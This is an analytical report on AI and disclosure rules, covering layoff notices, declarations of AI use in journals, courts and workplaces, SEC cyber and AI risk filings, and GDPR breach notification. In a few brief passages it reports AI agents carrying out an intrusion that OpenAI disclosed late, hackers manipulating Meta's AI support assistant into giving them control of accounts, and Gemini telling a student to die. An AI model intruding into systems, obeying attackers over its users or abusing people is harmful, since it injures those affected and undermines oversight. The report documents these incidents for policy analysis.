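This bill raises the fine, but it also requires employers that attribute layoffs to AI to pay 90 days of wages, or about $2 million for 100 workers earning $80,000 a year. An employer that can attribute the cuts to a weak market avoids that payment, and the bill's "substantial part" wording makes this easier to do. Tying payment to disclosure gives companies a much stronger reason to offer other explanations for their layoffs, so the state would need a way to test those explanations.

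Other states have followed New York's first step. In October 2026, Connecticut began requiring employers to address AI in layoff notices. California's governor signed SB 951 on September 30, and from July 2027 employers there must disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure. The state will publish quarterly totals. The law leaves the existing penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. In Congress, a bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor.

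California's version will be a useful comparison because the statute itself contains the duty, so employers can't treat the question as optional. If California employers start naming AI in their filings while New York employers still leave the box unchecked, then uncertainty about whether New York's question is mandatory was a large part of the problem. If California's totals are also near zero while companies keep crediting AI in their announcements, regulators will have good reason to compare the filings with the announcements.

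## Declarations of AI use by researchers, lawyers and employees

An employer can answer New York's layoff form truthfully only if it knows which tasks AI has taken over, and its staff may not have told it. Journals, courts and companies have asked people to declare their use of AI. Most people who use it seem not to declare it, although the share who do varies widely with how the institution asks. There is much less evidence on whether such rules reduce AI use.

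### Papers that declare AI use

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of those policies allowed authors to use AI if they declared it.

He and Bu estimated how much AI writing the papers contained from their adjectives, because language models use some adjectives more often than human authors do. They treated each large batch of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI text and calculated the proportions that best fitted its adjectives. The estimated AI share rose steeply from 2023, about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

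A full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found 76, or 0.1%, that stated AI had helped with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, when the estimated AI share was roughly 17%, about 40 times as high.

He and Bu suggest that policies may be encouraging some authors to declare AI use, but their figures give this little support. Two-thirds of the 76 declarations came from journals with a policy, but about 70% of journals had one, so this is about what one would expect if policies made no difference. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that the study doesn't establish that policies caused the increase. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to have much effect.

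### What a text detector can support

The 40-to-1 ratio compares an estimate for a whole batch of abstracts with a count of individual papers, so it can't show which papers should have carried a declaration. The method also doesn't distinguish between using AI to write three paragraphs and using it to fix the grammar, and an author who only had it fix the grammar may not have thought that worth declaring.

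Commercial detectors judge individual texts, and the best evidence for their accuracy comes from papers written before ChatGPT existed. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. It wrongly flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts written before ChatGPT, or 0.22%. In 2024 it flagged 2,749 of 11,959, or 23%. At the earlier error rate, only about 26 of those would be mistakes, so AI use was clearly widespread. But the detector couldn't distinguish text written by AI from text AI had edited or translated.

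Detectors can also miss a lot of AI use. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a different detector on 7,251 articles in the medical journal JAMA Network Open. It flagged 195, only six of which carried a declaration. In total, 15 articles declared AI help with the writing, so the detector missed nine of them. Their authors may have used too little AI to reach the detector's threshold of 10% AI text.

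A study of orthopaedic articles reported that about 90% contained AI text and 1% disclosed it. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* argues that deliberate non-compliance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the detector may be oversensitive and journals' rules are inconsistent. Detectors can therefore show that undeclared AI use is common, but they can't yet produce a reliable compliance rate.

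### How the question changes the answer

He and Bu's 0.1% is probably too low for journals generally, because most of the full texts they could download were open-access versions. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) used a more representative sample of 12,866 engineering articles, including subscription-only ones. The share declaring AI help with the text rose from 1.1% in 2024 to 3.7% in 2025. Most of the declarations came from one publisher, Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate statement on AI. In 2025, 7.0% of Elsevier's articles declared such help, compared with 1.3% for all other publishers combined.

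Some publishers ask about AI use on the submission form. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* that 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts sent to BMJ Group journals in 2024 declared AI use. The cancer association also requires disclosure, but fewer than 25% of its authors disclosed their AI use, according to a Nature report quoted in Price (2025), *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. That compliance rate is poor, but far higher than one in 40.

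Editors may also know about AI use that isn't disclosed to readers. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network Open. Wolfrath and colleagues found such declarations in 0.2% of the published articles they checked. The two studies cover different periods, and the second counted only help with writing, so the true difference is probably smaller.

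Computer scientists declare AI use far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found declarations in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, and in 40% of 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR encouraged a separate section on AI use and announced that it would reject without review any paper that used AI extensively and didn't disclose it (ICLR 2025). The threat of rejection may have increased declarations, but so may the separate section and computer scientists' unusual comfort with AI.

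Many of these declarations contain little information. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions, and a detector flagged it as AI-generated. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose policy many conferences follow, tells uncertain authors to "err on the side of caution" and disclose, which encourages them to over-report to protect themselves.

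Authors also mostly declare uses that few people object to. Of the ICLR declarations, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, while 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, the task for which surveyed researchers considered disclosure most necessary. Editing may be more common, but some declarations are probably incomplete. In a Nature survey of 5,000 researchers, cited in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports that only about 3.5% of authors who made a disclosure mentioned generating text. ICLR's current *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a disclosure section and lists the research tasks that authors should disclose, which makes it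 harder to omit important ones by accident.

### Certificates in court

Judges began asking for declarations after lawyers cited cases that chatbots had invented. In the best-known example, Mata v. Avianca, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. That year Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, started requiring lawyers to certify either that AI would draft no part of a filing or that a person would check whatever it drafted, but they didn't have to say which.

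The Canadian Federal Court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) requires anyone who files a document containing AI-generated content for litigation to declare it in the first paragraph. Chief Justice Paul Crampton said that "three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 included this declaration, according to CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. Yet he told Law360 Canada, a legal news site, that more than half the room raises a hand when someone at a legal conference asks who uses AI, in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*.

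A show of hands is weak evidence of how often AI is used in court documents, many of which may be routine. But even if AI had contributed to only 1% of the filings, lawyers and litigants would have declared it in only one out of 70 of those filings. Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* reports that the court had promised not to think worse of a filing because of a declaration. That promise doesn't bind clients or opposing lawyers, who can also read the declaration.

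The court has threatened to impose costs for undisclosed AI use, but sanctions in reported cases mostly concern errors. Law360's *Federal Court provides guidance on use of AI in court proceedings* describes a 2024 case in which British Columbia's Supreme Court awarded costs against a lawyer over invented citations. Sookman (2026), in *Here is a speech I prepared for the JusticeNet Advisory Board Meeting*, lists several newer Canadian decisions in which courts and tribunals disregarded arguments based on non-existent cases. A lawyer who checks every citation leaves no such evidence of AI use, so these sanctions encourage her to check her work but give her hardly any reason to disclose that she used AI.

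No court appears to have published data showing that an order led to more declarations or less AI use. The Federal Court's count shows only that declarations remained rare.

### Hidden AI use at work

The largest workplace survey, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, covered 48,340 people worldwide. Business Insider's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI* reports that 57% of employees admitted to hiding their AI use and presenting AI-generated content as their own. That figure combines two behaviours that can occur separately.

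WalkMe, a software company, surveys American workers and asks separately whether they hide their AI use and whether they pass off AI-generated work as their own. In 2025, 48.8% of just over 1,000 workers, and 53.4% of the top executives among them, said they hid their AI use at work to avoid judgment, according to Fortune (2025). The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% that year to 32.5% in 2026, when WalkMe surveyed 2,037 working adults (Fortune, *Workers are lying less about AI*, 2026). Workers may have become more open, but they may also have become so used to AI that they no longer think of its output as somebody else's work.

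Survey figures for employees who keep their AI use quiet can include people who aren't hiding anything. In a survey for the software company Slingshot, 45% of employees said they kept quiet about using AI at work (BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*). The youngest workers often feared being judged, but older ones mostly saw no need to mention it. The sample was only 500 people, according to BriefGlance's *45% of Employees Conceal AI Use at Work, Citing Perception Fears*.

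Layoffs may make employees more likely to hide their AI use. In *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, Caldwell (2026) cites an April ResumeBuilder survey of 1,000 full-time US employees. Among those anxious about layoffs, 62.8% had never told their manager that AI was doing the work, rising to 74.3% at companies that had already cut staff. If that is right, the employers that have to fill in layoff notices may be among the least informed about what AI does for them.

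Bans don't reliably stop employees from using AI. In a 2026 survey by the software company PagerDuty, 66% of office workers said they had used AI tools they thought their employer didn't permit, and some used personal devices to hide it (TechRadar's *Intentionally hide using AI*). The risk of punishment seems low. Fortune (2026) reported that 78% of executives wanted to discipline unapproved AI use, but only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy, and 34% didn't know which tools their employer had approved.

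Where employers push AI, employees may instead claim to use it when they don't. In an Omni Calculator survey of 918 employed Americans, 26% said they had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team. An employer that asks its staff whether they use AI could therefore count too many users or too few, depending on which answer staff think it wants.

### The loss of trust after disclosure

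Workers have some reason to expect that others will judge them for using AI. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested whether people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks ranged from communication and analysis to art, and the people they judged included supervisors, subordinates and professors. Participants saw the same work with or without a disclosure of AI use.

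Trust fell in every experiment. It dropped by 18% among investors judging a company's advertisement and by 20% among clients of a graphic designer, according to Datbot, a software vendor that summarized the results. It fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so people who obey a disclosure rule still lose trust. They also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. This favours honesty only if exposure is likely enough. If admitting AI use lowers a client's trust by 18% and exposure lowers it by 27% (an invented figure), silence still loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds, and few lawyers or office workers face a risk close to that.

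No other team appears to have published an exact replication. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) reported a similar social penalty for using AI, which supports the general finding. Akpinar and colleagues' (2026) experiment on research abstracts, which Mohapatra and Pruthi summarize, had more mixed results. Without a disclosure, readers speculated about whether AI had written the text, and a disclosure settled the question and increased trust. But abstracts that readers knew were entirely AI-written scored lowest for quality and trust. If readers already suspect AI use, staying silent may earn an author little trust, so the penalty for disclosing could shrink as more readers come to assume AI use. Schilke and Reimann say in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

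### Less AI use, or better hidden AI use?

Requiring declarations seems so far to have left most AI use in place and undeclared. He and Bu found no significant difference in the growth of AI use between journals with such rules and journals without them, which suggests that the rules didn't put many authors off AI. But the rules were weakly enforced, so this doesn't show how people would respond to a serious risk of detection.

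Outright bans are a somewhat tougher test. In late 2023 the cancer association prohibited reviewers from using AI, and the number of reviews its detector flagged fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter. A change that small could easily be chance, and it didn't last. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 reviews, about 87 a quarter. ICML, an AI conference, imposed a real penalty. Its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organizers caught 398 reviewers who had used language models after explicitly agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers associated with them. The penalty may have deterred many others, but the number caught can't show how many.

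Even a lasting fall in detected AI use would be hard to interpret. Cokyasar found that words typical of language models became about 12% less common in engineering abstracts between June and December 2025. Authors might have used AI less, deleted the words that reveal it, or switched to newer models that use different words. "Crucial" and "showcase" became rarer while "robust" and "paradigm" spread, which fits the last two explanations better, but no study of finished text can show which is correct. Surveys have a different problem, because people who hide their AI use at work would have to admit it to a pollster.

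An employer could better measure how a declaration rule affects AI use by introducing the rule in randomly chosen teams and comparing software logs across all teams. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The logs would also need to cover personal phones, because otherwise a team that had moved its AI use off company computers would appear to have stopped using AI.

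## Cyber incidents and AI risks in securities filings

People who leave AI out of a declaration are rarely checked. Companies listed on US stock exchanges face stronger penalties if they mislead investors, because shareholders can sue them and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, can fine them. These companies must describe their main risks, including any from AI, and since December 2023 they must also report serious cyber incidents within days. Both duties cover only what matters to investors, so a company can leave out serious harm to other people if it is unlikely to affect the company's finances.

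### What counts as material

Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a company's shares. The test sets no minimum financial loss or number of victims. Losing $5 million to hackers could be material for a company with $20 million in annual revenue and trivial for one with $200 billion. Companies also have to consider effects that are harder to measure, such as damage to their reputation and the chance of lawsuits.

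Companies describe material risks in the "Risk Factors" section of their annual reports and update it in quarterly ones. They report cyber incidents on Form 8-K, which they use to announce major news between regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form gives a company four business days after it determines that an incident is material, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely impact. (Other laws separately require notices to privacy regulators and to the people whose data was stolen.)

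A listed company's deadline for reporting a cyberattack starts only when the company decides that investors would care about the attack, even if it already knows every detail. A carmaker's deadline for reporting a crash, by contrast, starts when it receives information about the crash. The SEC forbids listed companies to delay their decision unreasonably, but an outsider would find it hard to show when a company should have decided.

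### Reports of incidents that weren't material

Many of the first companies to report did so without waiting to find a material impact, although they could have exploited this by deciding slowly. The law firm Debevoise, which tracks the filings, counted 11 companies that used Item 1.05 in its first 100 days, nine of which identified no material impact (*100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K*, 2024). By late May 2024, 17 companies had used the item, and only two had stated that their incident was material, according to the law firm Weil's *SEC Division Director Provides Guidance on Form 8-K Cyber Incident Disclosure*.

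These companies seem to have been protecting themselves against being accused of filing late. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) found that nearly half of the companies that used Item 1.05 in the first year filed within four business days of detecting the incident, as if the deadline ran from detection. Filing early may also have done them little harm, since about two-thirds reported that the incident disrupted their operations, which customers might have noticed anyway.

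This defensive over-reporting made the form less useful. Item 1.05 is titled "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", but investors could not assume that an incident reported there was material. On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, asked companies to use Item 8.01, a general heading for voluntary news, for incidents they had not determined to be material. This guidance did not change the rule, but companies quickly followed it. The table uses Debevoise's counts.

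| Companies reporting cyber incidents | From the rule's start to the statement | From the statement to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Under Item 1.05, with a material impact identified in the first filing | 2 | 5 |
| Under Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |

After Gerding's statement, the share of Item 1.05 filers that identified a material impact at the outset rose from 12% to 56%. About four or five companies a month reported incidents both before and after the statement, so Gerding apparently got companies to sort their reports better without discouraging them from reporting. He gave cautious companies another place to file and didn't change any penalty.

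Item 8.01 imposes no deadline and requires no particular details, so a company can publish a few reassuring lines there and never say whether the incident was material. By the end of 2024, three companies had filed first under Item 8.01 and later under Item 1.05.

SEC staff also pressed companies for more detail, sending 14 letters about Item 1.05 filings between late May and late July 2024. One went to AT&T, which had disclosed that hackers stole call and text records covering nearly all of its customers. AT&T said it had not yet determined whether the theft was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. The staff asked why it had filed under Item 1.05 and rejected its argument that an incident could be material without having a material impact to describe. The staff's position is reasonable for a form aimed at investors, but it means that a phone company may not have to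 report a theft affecting almost all of its customers under Item 1.05.

### How much the rule brought out

The SEC's cyber rule probably increased disclosure. The law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 disclosures by 48 companies up to October 2024 and found that the number of incidents disclosed had risen by 60%, according to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025). Companies described the material impact of fewer than 10% of the incidents. Some of the rise may reflect more attacks, since the total number of attacks is unknown.

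Counts of cyber incident disclosures differ partly because some trackers count companies and others count filings. *Form 8-K Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2025) gives the law firm Wilson Sonsini's count of 80 filings by 54 companies up to January 2025. Of those filings, 51% were made under Item 1.05. A third of the companies had filed more than once about the same incident.

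The later figures are harder to reconcile. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 update from Debevoise, which found that 29 companies had used Item 1.05 and 50 had used Item 8.01, with five using both. If that is right, only three more companies had used Item 1.05, the mandatory item, since the end of 2024. But *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a list from the data vendor edgar.tools, shows 71 incidents at 48 companies under Item 1.05 by June 2026. So it isn't clear whether mandatory reports have nearly stopped or continued at a steady pace.

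Even 48 is a small number among several thousand listed companies. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) described the first year's filings as far fewer than the growth in ransomware and other attacks would suggest. Most attacks may be too small to matter to investors, or companies may not be disclosing some that do matter.

### Fines for misleading statements

The SEC's best-known recent cyber cases concerned companies that had disclosed something, but misleadingly. In October 2024 it fined four technology companies that had used Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. Hackers had inserted malicious code into Orion and used it to get into customers' systems. *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, the SEC press release reposted by Dissent (2024), sets out the charges and penalties.

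- Unisys paid $4 million. It had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which attackers took gigabytes of data.
- Avaya paid $1 million. It had said that the attacker accessed a "limited number" of emails, and left out at least 145 files in its cloud storage.
- Check Point paid $995,000 for describing intrusions and the risks from them in generic terms.
- Mimecast paid $990,000. It had disclosed the attack but not what kind of code the attacker took or how many encrypted credentials the attacker accessed.

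All of the SEC's orders relied on older laws against misleading investors, because the conduct came before the new incident rule took effect (Husch Blackwell, *SEC Charges Public Companies with Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, 2024). Avaya and Mimecast had in effect filed partial reports, and the SEC treated the missing details as material.

Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected that the charges focused on immaterial details, according to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*. If they were right, a cautious company would put more trivial details into its filings. The charge against Unisys looks different from those against Avaya and Mimecast, though, because an investor who reads that a risk is hypothetical gets a false picture if the company has already had two intrusions, however many files the attackers took.

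The SEC sued SolarWinds itself and its chief information security officer in October 2023. In July 2024, federal judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the claims, including a new theory that weak cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls. The SEC, under new leadership, dropped the remaining claims in November 2025. SolarWinds paid the SEC nothing, while four of its customers settled for a total of almost $7 million.

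The incident rule, Item 1.05, has so far stayed in place under the SEC's new leadership. Atkins opened a review of the SEC's main disclosure rules in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), aiming to avoid immaterial information. One idea is to shorten companies' annual descriptions of their cybersecurity policies, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. But the proposal the SEC published in November 2026 concerns executive pay, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) explains. As of early December, the SEC does not appear to have proposed any change to Item 1.05, and companies were still filing under it in June.

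### Attacks that companies kept quiet

Filings can't show how many attacks companies have concealed. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared the market's reaction to attacks that companies disclosed themselves with its reaction to attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month an attack came to light, companies' market value fell by about 0.7% if they had disclosed it and by about 3.6% if they had withheld it. They concluded that managers tend to disclose the milder attacks and withhold the severe ones.

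The price falls were then used to estimate when managers decide to disclose an attack. If investors already suspect one, the share price has partly fallen, so a manager gains less by keeping quiet. The estimates imply that managers disclose once investors think there is about a 40% chance that an attack has happened. OpenAI was in a similar position in July 2026, when it disclosed its agents' intrusion only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

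Severity may not explain the whole difference between 0.7% and 3.6%. Some investors may have sold because the company had hidden something, which is the extra cost of discovery (D′ minus D) in the first section's model. If the two groups of attacks had been equally severe, silence would have been cheaper whenever the chance of discovery was below about 19% (0.7 divided by 3.6). The study predates Item 1.05 and could not include attacks that nobody ever discovered. But it suggests that a typical fine adds little to shareholders' losses. A 3.6% fall costs the shareholders of a $10 billion company $360 million, or 90 times what Unisys paid.

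The law gives companies a further reason to say nothing. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) explains that under a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, investors can sue under a central anti-fraud provision over a half-truth but not over a pure omission, even if the SEC's rules required the missing information. The SEC can still punish silence, but as of May 2026 it had brought no case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. A company that says nothing therefore has mainly the SEC to worry about, while one that says a little, as Avaya did, may also face shareholder lawsuits.

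### When every company gives the same warning

Companies can also protect themselves by warning about every possible risk in advance. In 2011 the SEC issued guidance that the existing duty to describe risks extended to cyber risks. Earlier research had found that companies' risk disclosures were associated with later breaches, so investors could learn something from them. Li, No and Wang (2018), as summarized by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that the association weakened after the guidance, as companies began to disclose cyber risks regardless of their exposure.

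Suppose hackers will breach 20 of 100 companies next year. If 30 companies warn of cyber risk and 12 of those suffer a breach, an investor who reads a warning should put the chance of a breach at 40%, twice the average. If 95 companies give the warning, including all 20 that will be breached, the chance after reading one is 21%. That is barely above the 20% average, so the investor learns almost nothing from the warnings even though they are all true.

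Companies have little reason to stop using boilerplate risk warnings. Adding a sentence that competitors have also published does a company no harm, whereas leaving it out could help shareholders in a lawsuit. The SEC tried to discourage boilerplate in its case against Check Point. It had previously objected when companies called a risk hypothetical after an incident had occurred. Willkie's *The SEC Settles Enforcement Actions with Four Companies for Cyber Disclosure Failures* (2024) notes that the SEC objected this time because the warning was generic and not tailored to the company. But the SEC brought the case only after Check Point had suffered an intrusion, and a company that has had no incident runs little risk by using boilerplate.

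Among the large US companies in the S&P 500, the share that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to Conference Board figures that Allmendinger and colleagues cite.

### Matching AI incidents to companies' warnings

Allmendinger and colleagues then tested whether these warnings cover the harm AI systems actually do. They gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. They then identified the organizations that provided or deployed each system and collected 18,229 SEC filings from 328 of them.

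The researchers used language models to label each incident with one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities or false information, and to label passages about AI in the companies' risk factors with the same types. They counted an incident as previously disclosed if the filings in force when it began mentioned its risk type. They then looked at the company's next annual or quarterly report and checked whether the company had reported the incident on a form such as the 8-K. They had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

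Two incidents from November 2024 show how the matching works. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Its parent company, Alphabet, disclosed that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next report.

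| Company disclosed the incident's risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies left out some types of risk far more often than others. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, in which an AI system malfunctioned, made errors or came under attack. They did so for only four (2%) of the 169 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include disinformation, surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable news and the concentration of power.

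Companies disclosed the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). They also rarely rewrote their warnings afterwards. Where a company had already disclosed the type of risk, it left the passage unchanged after 45% of incidents and made unspecific edits after another 44%. In 2026, for example, hackers manipulated Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. Meta had warned of such vulnerabilities in January, and its later changes to the passage did not mention the incident.

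The share of incidents whose risk type companies left out fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the timing suggests that companies were responding more to public discussion of AI than to their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. Part of the improvement in coverage may therefore be boilerplate, like the kind that spread after the 2011 guidance on cyber risks.

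Tesla is an exception. It had disclosed the type of risk behind 93% of its incidents before they happened, often in specific terms, warning that its cars had been in fatal accidents and would be again. Yet for years it kept the narratives of its crash reports from the public. General warnings help protect Tesla from shareholder lawsuits, so it has reason to publish them even while withholding detailed accounts of individual crashes, which mostly help its critics.

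### How far to trust the match

Matching by risk type favors companies. In a sample of 94 covered incidents, two language models checked whether the company's warning described the kind of harm that had occurred, and each found that it did in 89. But one model classified 43 of those 89 warnings as general remarks about the company's AI or as warnings about a different system. For example, the method counted Microsoft as having disclosed the risk that Bing's chatbot would invent things in long conversations, because the company had written that "AI algorithms may be flawed". A stricter test would have put well over half of the incidents in the undisclosed group.

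The 2% figure for social harms is less solid than the overall result because it depends more on how finely the risks are divided. When the researchers used seven broad categories instead of 24, the undisclosed share of all incidents fell only from 50% to 42%, but the share for social harms fell from 98% to 58%. The broad categories combine damage to the news supply with ordinary false information, so a warning about chatbot errors counts as disclosing both. Allmendinger and colleagues reasonably prefer the finer division, since a company that warns of chatbot errors has not disclosed that its search engine might harm newspapers. Social harms were the less disclosed group under every division.

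The search for passages may also have made social harms look more neglected than they were. It included only sentences that named AI or an AI technique, plus the sentences on either side. If a social media company warned at length about misinformation on its platform but didn't mention algorithms or AI nearby, the search would miss the warning.

The choice of incidents also has limits, because the databases depend on news coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. These exclude private companies, even though OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The labels look fairly reliable, since the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. However, the check of the 94 covered incidents used that model and another from the same developer.

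### Why harm to others stays out of the filings

A company can sometimes legally leave a type of risk out of a filing, because it has to disclose a harm to other people only if that harm is likely to hurt the company through fines, lawsuits, lost customers or something else that investors care about. If a car's software fails, the victims can sue and the regulator can order a recall, but if a company's systems spread disinformation, the damage falls on the public at large and usually no single person has a claim. In 245 of 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety and failures, companies warned only of harm to themselves.

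Fraud fits the same explanation. For 42% of fraud incidents, companies had not disclosed that type of risk, a higher share than for other risks that one would expect to threaten a business directly. Deepfake advertisements on Facebook can cost victims a lot of money, but US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

Company size also affects disclosure. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72, even when AI systems had injured workers or failed customers. An injury claim that would be material for a small robotics firm is negligible for Amazon, so the materiality test requires the least disclosure from the companies whose systems reach the most people.

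Allmendinger and colleagues did not measure what any incident cost, so they can't rule out that companies hid some material incidents. But the same companies disclosed some harms and omitted others, which favours the paper's explanation. Alphabet had previously disclosed the risk type of 66% of its system failures, and Microsoft 60%, but neither had done so for any of its social harms.

One possible remedy is impact materiality, which would make companies disclose serious risks to other people whether or not investors would lose money. European sustainability reporting combines this test with one for financial materiality, but none of the ten topics in the European standards specifically concerns AI. Critics can fairly reply that securities law exists to protect investors and that AI laws should protect everyone else. But the EU's AI Act has companies report serious incidents to the authorities,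 not to the public.

The other remedy is to make the harm expensive for the company, so that it becomes material under the existing test. Britain's online safety regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, a fine that any investor would want to know about. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which would rarely be material by itself, so the law gives a listed developer little reason to warn its shareholders about the incidents it covers.

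Congress has occasionally required disclosures without a materiality test. In 2010 it ordered mine operators to list safety violations and deaths in their securities filings, whether or not investors would find them important. Injuries at the mines fell afterwards, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. One idea in the SEC's current review is to move these figures from companies' quarterly reports to a separate filing.

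## Notification of personal-data breaches

Under US securities law, a company may not have to report a theft of customers' data if investors wouldn't care about it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has instead required organizations since May 2018 to report breaches that put people at risk, even if the breach costs them little. American states began passing breach-notification laws in 2003, and all fifty had one by 2018.

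### The European rule

Under the GDPR, a personal-data breach is any breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, according to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*. A hospital that mails a test result to the wrong patient has had a breach, even though no hacker was involved. Its obligations then depend on the risk to the person whose data was disclosed.

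| Risk to the people affected | Keep an internal record | Notify the regulator | Tell the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Yes | No | No |
| Risk | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours | No |
| High risk | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, without undue delay |

Under Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, the 72 hours start once the organization has "become aware" of the breach. European regulators take this to mean a reasonable degree of certainty that personal data has been compromised, which leaves time for a short investigation before the 72 hours begin. An organization that misses the deadline must give its reasons, and one that doesn't yet have all the facts can send them in stages. Article 34 covers the duty to tell the people affected.

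The fine for breaking either article can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to poor data security, but doubles if the regulator treats it as a violation of the GDPR's basic principles. An organization that truthfully reports a breach can therefore alert the regulator to an offence with a higher maximum fine than failing to report.

The duty to keep records has no equivalent in most of the AI rules covered so far. An organization that decides a breach is too minor to report must still record what happened, the effects and its response, so that the regulator can check the decision later. New York City's law on hiring tools, by contrast, lets an employer decide that its software isn't covered without recording why. But the record only helps if somebody asks to see it, and an organization willing to hide a breach may leave it out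 of the record too.

### Calls to be on the safe side

Breach reports to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) jumped when the GDPR took effect. According to Pinsent Masons' *ICO shares insight on data breach reporting requirements*, the office received about 1,750 reports in June 2018, more than four times as many as in March or April.

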